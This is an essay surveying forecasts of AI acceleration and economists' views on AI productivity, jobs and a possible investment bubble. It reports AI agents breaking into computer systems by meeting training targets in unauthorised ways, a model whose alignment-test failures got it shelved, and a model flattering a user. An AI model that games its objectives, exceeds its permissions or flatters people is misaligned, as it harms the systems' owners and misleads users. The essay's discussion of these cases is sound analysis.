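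*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The most likely bottleneck is experiments. Copies of an AI that does research need chips, as do the experiments they propose, so a chip shortage would slow both.

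### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

In an intelligence explosion, each AI improvement speeds up the next one enough that the pace of progress keeps rising. A one-time doubling of the pace wouldn't be enough. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from each improvement to the next would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

The simplest such loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another of the same size. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, each gain would be only a tenth to a fifth as large as the one before, and all the later gains together would add 11% to 25% to the first. Naam expects a weak loop because real research is harder than benchmarks, ideas get harder to find, and companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the current pace. Keeping up that pace may also require better AI, which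 would explain how Google could rely on AI without speeding up.

Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens this point in Anthropic's case. The report doesn't refute the rest of Naam's argument, because it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical condition for capabilities to grow without limit by a fixed date: the time each trip around the loop takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. If one generation of models takes six months to build, the next three, the next a month and a half, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But if training a model always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 generations a year, however capable the models are. Progress could still be extremely fast. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days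 would make the minimum time per generation much longer.

Lambert expects rapid progress, but not towards general superintelligence, because AI is improving the engineering of models more than the ideas behind them. Training speed and the cost of an answer are easy to measure, so agents can work on them without much human judgement. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at this engineering within a few years, and thinks research on pretraining the current kind of model could be automated in two to three. But the chips limit how much better software can save. Further savings would require companies to design chips and models together, which takes longer. Cheaper experiments would help researchers test ideas, but wouldn't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

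By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects faster progress than he did earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics, where many people had also expected human judgement to remain necessary for longer. These results are a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do. But AI research depends on experiments, so it may not advance as quickly as mathematics did, and experiments in many other fields are even slower.

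In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had argued in earlier essays that research depends on computing power and experiments as well as intelligence, and that automating the whole economy takes many abilities besides research skill. Even so, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

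## What do economists now say about the parrot view and the ceiling?

Economists write a great deal about AI, but mostly about jobs, investment and productivity. Few have said outright that the parrot view is out of date or that AI has no ceiling in sight, and general optimism about AI does not imply either claim. An economist who expects AI to raise productivity may have no opinion on whether a language model understands what its text is about, since machines that understand nothing, such as tractors, also raise productivity.

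### Learning Latin from a parrot

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to stating a position outright. Every day a small open-weight model from Alibaba gives him a sentence from one of Cicero's speeches to translate. *Stochastic Parrots on the Palatine Hill* describes one exchange in which his first attempt was clumsy and the model produced three smoother versions. When he asked whether the stuttering rhythm wasn't faithful to Cicero, he got a long, flattering reply that agreed and explained how a Latin orator piles up clauses before a climax. DeLong found the flattery excessive, but the exercise had served its purpose by getting him to think about Latin grammar for ten minutes.

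DeLong's explanation of why this worked is close to the parrot view. For centuries, teachers have written down this kind of exchange, in which a student offers a translation and the teacher weighs it against others. A model trained on that text can continue such an exchange plausibly, whether or not what it writes is true. DeLong adds that people do something similar. At a seminar in Oxford, he and another economic historian, Kevin O'Rourke, kept making the same points, and he concluded that both were repeating their teacher, Jeffrey Williamson.

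One of DeLong's readers noticed that the model had only polished DeLong's English without going back to the Latin, in which Cicero tells Catiline that everyone *in this city* outside his conspiracy fears and hates him. The city appears in the previous sentence, which the model had not sent, and DeLong's final version still left it out. This is the danger Bender warns about, since a fluent explanation had persuaded DeLong, a careful reader, that the lesson went well. DeLong was using a model that runs on his own computer, and a leading model might have done better.

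Another reader remarked that a parrot that ends up teaching you Latin is no longer just a parrot. DeLong (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots & Subturing Minds*, agreed that a language model may be a stochastic parrot but, in use among people, "does not act as a stochastic parrot". But he added that a printed grammar can also teach Latin, although it has no mind, because its reader supplies the teacher's voice. So a model that teaches Latin doesn't necessarily understand it. DeLong therefore rejects the parrot description of how models behave in use, but leaves open the possibility that it correctly describes what they are.

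Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics, told the technology analyst Azeem Azhar that "even skeptics have to admit" how impressively AI has overcome all the previous barriers (Krugman, 2026, *Talking With Azeem Azhar*). He made no forecast about future barriers, and he also called the models unpredictable and unreliable.

Asked on a podcast for the probability of transformative AI, the economist and blogger Noah Smith said 100%, because "It's here", according to Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*. His hosts then defined the term as economic growth of over 20% in at least one of the next 20 years, and he called that unlikely. Smith thinks AI is already transformative but expects obstacles to its effect, so an economist can be enthusiastic about AI without predicting rapid growth.

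Tyler Cowen writes about AI more often than almost any other economist, but his 2026 pamphlet on the future of economics is about a different question. Kling's *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI* quotes a passage in which Cowen argues that mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists are outcompeting economists in finance, partly through machine learning. A method can predict prices better than economic theory does even if nobody has settled whether it understands markets.

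In *AI: heading for the Holy Grail?*, Michael Roberts (2026) takes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seriously and asks what comes next if AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics. Roberts, a Marxist economist, has mostly written about the likelihood of an AI-driven financial crash. He recalls that the late Nobel laureate William Nordhaus projected from existing trends that AI and robots would take about a century to take over from people. Roberts reports that AI companies now claim it will take a few years, but one can accept the proof without accepting that timetable.

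Some outsiders think economists have been slow to notice the change. In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* (Ferguson, 2026), the film-maker Charles Ferguson accuses the mainstream of "tunnel vision", though he also thinks young technologists are too optimistic about the benefits.

### Twenty economists or an AI

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, has made the boldest claim about what today's models can do in economics. In October 2026 he told a reporter that if he ran the council today and had to choose between current AI systems and 20 staff members who had PhDs or would go on to earn them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI.

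The reaction was mostly negative, including from friends and former colleagues. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) regrets choosing an example so provocative that it ended the conversation he had hoped to start. He doesn't withdraw it, though, and now suspects he understated the case. The council had about 35 staff when he ran it, and he believes about ten people with AI could do most of its work.

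Some critics replied that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. Furman disagrees. He says a chair spends the day in meetings, briefing the President, testifying to Congress and talking to academics, while a junior economist mostly works on a computer, analysing data and writing and emailing memos. Furman did the junior job under President Clinton, and thinks AI could do 95% of it if senior economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen directed the work. The other 5% was errands, such as finding Stiglitz a clean tie.

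Furman also worked at the National Economic Council, where similar people spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. He thinks its junior staff are safer than some experienced economists at the CEA, so on this view seniority isn't what protects a job. Standard measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI would probably miss this difference, since both groups are White House economists.

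Furman acknowledges that he offers almost no data, so this is the informed opinion of someone who has done both jobs. It also concerns reproducing the council's past work, for which the staff had already decided which questions were worth answering. Furman treats deciding what to do next as a different and more important problem. Choosing the AI has another drawback. He became a competent chair partly by spending years as a junior, and a council without juniors would have to find its future chairs elsewhere.

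The economists Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran a model over 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with a paper so that others can reproduce its results. At one working day per package, a research assistant would need about 18 years to get through them all. Such a project can therefore answer questions about a whole discipline that nobody would have paid people to investigate. But it is easier to check whether code produces the published number than whether the method suited the question, so the project is stronger evidence of the model's speed than of its judgement.

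*Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) divides knowledge work into producing an output, verifying that it is correct, and judging whether it is what anyone wanted. AI has made producing output much cheaper. Furman's example fits this division well, since he produced memos as a junior and Stiglitz and Yellen judged them. If AI lets one office produce ten times as many memos, the senior people may run out of time to read them.

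### Distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, is the best-known sceptic among economists, but he doesn't call language models parrots. He says there is "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities. He complained in 2026 that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects his posts along with Gans's replies. In those posts, Acemoglu argues that people confuse intelligence with the autonomous pursuit of goals. Plants and insects also pursue goals, but he sees intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings.

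Acemoglu was responding partly to incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. He suspects the agents did what their training rewarded. Developers had trained them to meet measurable targets that nobody could specify completely, and the agents met those targets in ways no one had authorised. He concludes that the models resemble "a brittle house of cards", which becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it.

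That conclusion is a prediction of an unusual kind of ceiling, one on reliability under pressure. The diagnosis is sound, but the prediction has less support. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents became more than twice as likely to finish tasks of four to eight hours without help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability breaks down as the work gets more demanding. On the other hand, OpenAI had to shelve a stronger model that autumn because it fell short in alignment tests, so greater ability can evidently come with worse behaviour.

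Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the same point in his reply. He describes the incidents as cases of intelligence that is "super AND distorted", and notes that AI safety researchers have worried about this for years. He agrees with Acemoglu that people always choose the objective a machine-learning system pursues, and that their preferences end up in the product.

Acemoglu and Gans disagree about the remedy. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains, much as laboratories contain dangerous pathogens. Gans objects that this would halt most experimentation and leave the rest to a few organisations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, since societies have learned to manage people, who have distortions too. He admits to a bias, because his start-up would probably not have survived such rules. His comparison with people is also weak because a company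 may run a million copies of a flawed model, while a person's bad judgement stays with one person.

### Feathers and hens

Lars Christensen, a Danish economist, argues that the technology has a built-in limit. In Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), he cites tests from 2025. In one, by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, every model did 30% to 40% worse in a conversation of several turns than on a single question. In another, by Chroma, models did worse as they were given more text, even when they could find the relevant facts in it. Christensen writes that more information usually sharpens an economist's analysis but makes a language model's worse. He calls this a fundamental limitation that more hardware won't fix.

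The tests found a real weakness, but tests of existing models cannot show that it is "fundamental". More context can also help. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when software preserved and condensed its earlier reasoning.

Christensen's other argument is about model collapse, the decline that can follow when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. He compares it to a Hans Christian Andersen story in which a hen loses one feather and the other hens retell the news until it becomes a rumour that five hens have plucked themselves bare. The comparison fits text that nobody checks. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, however, a program checks each attempt before the model learns from it, so errors are less likely to build up.

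Gary Smith of Pomona College has long argued that computers don't know what words mean, and he also expects diminishing returns from scale. Judging by the scaling law, diminishing returns are a better reason to expect progress to be expensive than to expect limits on what models can do.

### Where 0.66% comes from

Acemoglu's most influential contribution is his estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when an economy gets more from the same resources.

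The reasoning starts from a standard result in economics. If a task accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same resources. For many tasks together:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu built up each of the two terms from other researchers' findings:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, are ones that AI could affect.
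2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. The share of tasks affected is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%.
3. In early experiments, AI reduced the labour cost of a task by about 27% on average.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn. He argued that AI would do less well where success depends on context and there is no objective measure to learn from. He anticipated the current debate about checkable and open-ended work by two years.

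Three of the numbers depend on what AI can do. Better models can affect more tasks, cheaper and more reliable models are profitable to use in more places, and agents that finish a job save more labour than chatbots that help with it. The table replaces these numbers with invented values, first one at a time and then together.

| | Tasks AI could affect | Profitable to use | Labour saved | Gain over ten years |
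|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| AI can do more kinds of task | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| More companies find it worthwhile | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| AI does more of each task | 20% | 23% | 60% | 1.5% |
| All three changes | 40% | 50% | 60% | 6.4% |
| AI does every affected task alone | 20% | 100% | 100% | 10.7% |

Because the numbers multiply, roughly doubling all three raises the gain almost tenfold, to about 0.6% a year. That would matter a great deal to a rich country. But as the last row shows, even if AI took over all the labour in Acemoglu's original fifth of tasks, at no cost, productivity would rise by only about 1% a year for a decade. Anyone who forecasts explosive growth has to believe that AI will reach far beyond that fifth, or that it will do something the formula leaves out.

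The formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years. After the proofs of autumn 2026, that assumption most needs re-examining, although a theorem can take decades to affect what people buy. The formula is also accurate only for small changes. When some tasks become very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so further savings on those tasks matter less.

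Current usage provides a rough check on Acemoglu's estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites a 2026 national survey in which American workers used generative AI for about 5% of their working hours, slightly more than the 4.6% of tasks Acemoglu allowed for by 2034. If AI cut costs by 14.4% in those hours, productivity would already be about 0.7% higher. But people can use AI for an hour without saving any time, as programmers did in METR's first trial, so usage overstates the gain by an unknown amount.

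### What the productivity and job figures show

So far, nobody has found that gain in the national statistics. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, claims there has been "zero financial payoff" from AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. He cites profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker, which are rising at the seven largest technology companies in the S&P 500 share index and flat at the other 493. He also sees no lift from AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which corrects for how intensively businesses use their existing workers and machines.

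Flat profit margins alone would be weak evidence that AI has had little effect. If every law firm used AI to cut its costs by 10%, competition would push fees down, so clients would benefit and margins would stay the same. Revenue per worker and total factor productivity are better measures, and their failure to rise is evidence against a large effect. But a small effect is still possible. An effect of the size Acemoglu forecast would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, too little to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

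Noah Smith pointed to a more hopeful number, US productivity growth of perhaps 2.7% in 2025, though he was unsure what had caused it. Labour productivity, the usual headline measure, also rises when companies give workers more equipment, and it can rise when they run that equipment harder. The San Francisco Fed's measure excludes both effects, so a good year for the headline figure doesn't contradict Slok.

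AI has raised economic output in ways that don't depend on whether it works. Building a data centre adds to a country's output, just as building a hotel does before the first guest arrives. Rising share prices also encourage people to spend, which Goldman Sachs estimates added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects the overall boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027.

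That forecast does not imply a ceiling in the technology, because investment contributes to growth only when it increases. If companies spent $400 billion one year, $600 billion the next and $700 billion the year after (invented figures), the contribution would halve from $200 billion to $100 billion even though spending kept rising. Hatzius expects AI investment to pay off eventually in higher productivity and profits.

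One way that could happen is for companies to manage with fewer workers, and Goldman sees some early signs of this. Among American industries outside manufacturing, those where more businesses use AI have had slower employment growth and higher unemployment. The link is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Industries with many office workers adopted AI first, and some of them might have cut back anyway after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

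Young workers deserve the closest attention because beginners do much of the work that Furman thinks AI can take over. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Furman links to this work when he writes about difficult problems in certain pockets of the labour market. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

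These findings fit together if companies have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff. They also fit a general slump in hiring, which hits young people hardest because they are looking for their first jobs. The Canadian result supports the slump explanation. The Stanford gap is harder to explain that way, since it is between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs.

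### Why able models may change little

Slow adoption is the simplest reason to doubt the models' effect while accepting their abilities. In Census Bureau data that Goldsmith-Pinkham presents, only about 25% of American businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. About 61% of working-age adults use generative AI at least sometimes, but only 14% use it every day. Credit card records show that about 3% of individuals pay $20 or more a month for it. After three months, 65% of new OpenAI subscribers were still paying, compared with over 80% for services like Spotify and Netflix.

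Universities and technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI, which may lead people who write about it to overestimate how common it is. DeLong's *Rashomon-AI*, from earlier in 2026, offers a counterexample in Chad Orzel, a physicist who is comfortable with code and willing to try new tools. Orzel asked a model to turn about 150 rows of survey answers into a table, and it twice invented the contents before producing something usable. For budgets and staffing, he had to check every number, which took almost as long as finding the numbers himself. DeLong reasoned that if AI were already a general-purpose aid for knowledge workers, people like Orzel would have reorganised their work around it. He judged its everyday value "narrow and incremental, not transformational". One physicist's experience is limited evidence, and agents have improved at spreadsheet tasks, but checking their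 work still takes time.

Economic historians have seen a similar delay with electricity. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, and factories took roughly 35 years to become much more productive. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Azhar, citing the economic historian Paul David, told Krugman that about half of American companies had electrified before productivity rose. By the Census figure, AI adoption is at about half that level, and a business can count as a user without having rearranged anything.

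Azhar also met executives from about 30 financial companies in New York. All planned to spend more on AI the following year, but none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point in their business. They may be spending money to learn how to use the technology, as the first factory owners with electric motors did. Each may also be afraid of being the only one to stop.

Another group of economists, Alex Imas and co-authors, distinguishes two thresholds that AI must cross: competence at individual tasks and coordination within a company, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. A model might pass the first long before the second. Their scenarios for science assume that AI takes over all the work that isn't physical, though biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. The projected increase in output ranges from a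 doubling in some fields to fifteenfold in computer science and statistics.

Noah Smith doubts 20% growth because of the same sort of bottleneck, but across the whole economy. People spend most of their money on things like housing, health care and education, where land, energy and regulation limit what software can change. AI could supply unlimited films and apps without making housing cheaper. His hosts suggested investors might build automated factories wherever a government would allow them. Smith granted this was possible, but the factories would still need electricity and parts, and they wouldn't solve a housing shortage in California.

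The podcast also discusses whether investors expect explosive growth. With growth of 20% a year, an income of $50,000 would reach about $310,000 in ten years. People who expected that would want to borrow and spend now rather than save, and interest rates would soar. Long-term rates in rich countries have risen by only about one percentage point since early 2026, and Hatzius attributes part of that to government deficits and borrowing for AI. Smith doesn't trust economists' models of interest rates, but he agrees that share prices also suggest robust growth rather than anything like a "god machine". Markets can be wrong about a technology, and they had no way to price the Riemann proof before it appeared.

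Furman gives a different kind of reason, which is that most people may not need further improvement. He compares AI models to cars that used to go 200 miles an hour and now go 1,000. Racing drivers want the newest one, but the old one is fine for everybody else. Slok says large companies are similarly unwilling to pay for the latest model and increasingly treat AI as a cost to control. He thinks they will struggle to turn cheap intelligence into profit because "in business, intelligence is mostly judgment".

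This argument works for letters, invoices and most office software. It is weaker for research, where one user's work can affect everyone else. Very few people will ever ask a model to design a drug, but if one of them succeeds, millions may take it. The average user's satisfaction with last year's model is therefore a better guide to AI companies' sales than to the technology's eventual benefits.

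### Is it a bubble?

Sales matter to the people who have paid for the data centres. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a discussion from November 2026, Krugman, Furman and Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, consider whether those people have paid too much. None of the three is certain. Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" because the companies are spending far more than any plausible earnings forecast could justify, and increasingly with borrowed money. But he also expects AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally.

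These views are consistent, and Krugman uses the internet boom of the 1990s to explain why. The technology became as important as its enthusiasts had hoped, but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. Furman sees a similar danger for AI companies because their customers can easily change suppliers. Google won about 90% of the search market, whereas somebody who finds Claude too expensive can ask Claude how to move to ChatGPT. This competition benefits customers but makes it harder for companies to recover the cost of their data centres.

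DeLong thinks the largest companies are building defensively, because Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta each fear that another company's AI will come between them and their customers. They spend to prevent this, whatever the technology earns. If he is right, the scale of investment is weak evidence of how useful AI will be, and smaller investors would be wrong to take it as a sign that well-informed people foresee profits.

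The case against a bubble starts with revenue. Azhar put spending on AI at an annual rate of $150 billion at the end of May 2026, compared with $90 billion over the previous 12 months, counting each dollar once even if it passes through several companies. This spending was growing faster than spending on mobile phones or the internet had. Krugman replied that it was only about half a percent of the American economy. When Azhar told him that AI-related shares made up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, Krugman called it "a huge mismatch". Constantin reports that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the rise in American shares in 2025. Azhar answered Krugman that railway companies made up 60% of the market in 1900, after the worst of their crashes, and that new general-purpose technologies have often produced a few enormous winners. But he thought the quality of the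 financing had worsened over nine months.

Krugman doesn't see a popular craze in the AI boom, though one usually accompanies a bubble. In the late 1990s bars showed the financial news instead of sport, and before 2008 television ran programmes about buying and reselling houses. Most of the money now comes from established companies run by people who were already billionaires, and he wonders whether the boom is "a tech-bro midlife crisis".

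Furman distrusts his own judgement on this because he decided in April 2017 that Tesla was a bubble. Investors valued it above Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year and they made about 10 million. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so even a collapse would hardly prove him right. DeLong was similarly confident that Uber would fail. Furman adds that a small chance of one company coming to dominate the world economy could justify almost any share price today. He keeps his savings in a global share fund, while Bernstein has sold some of his AI investments.
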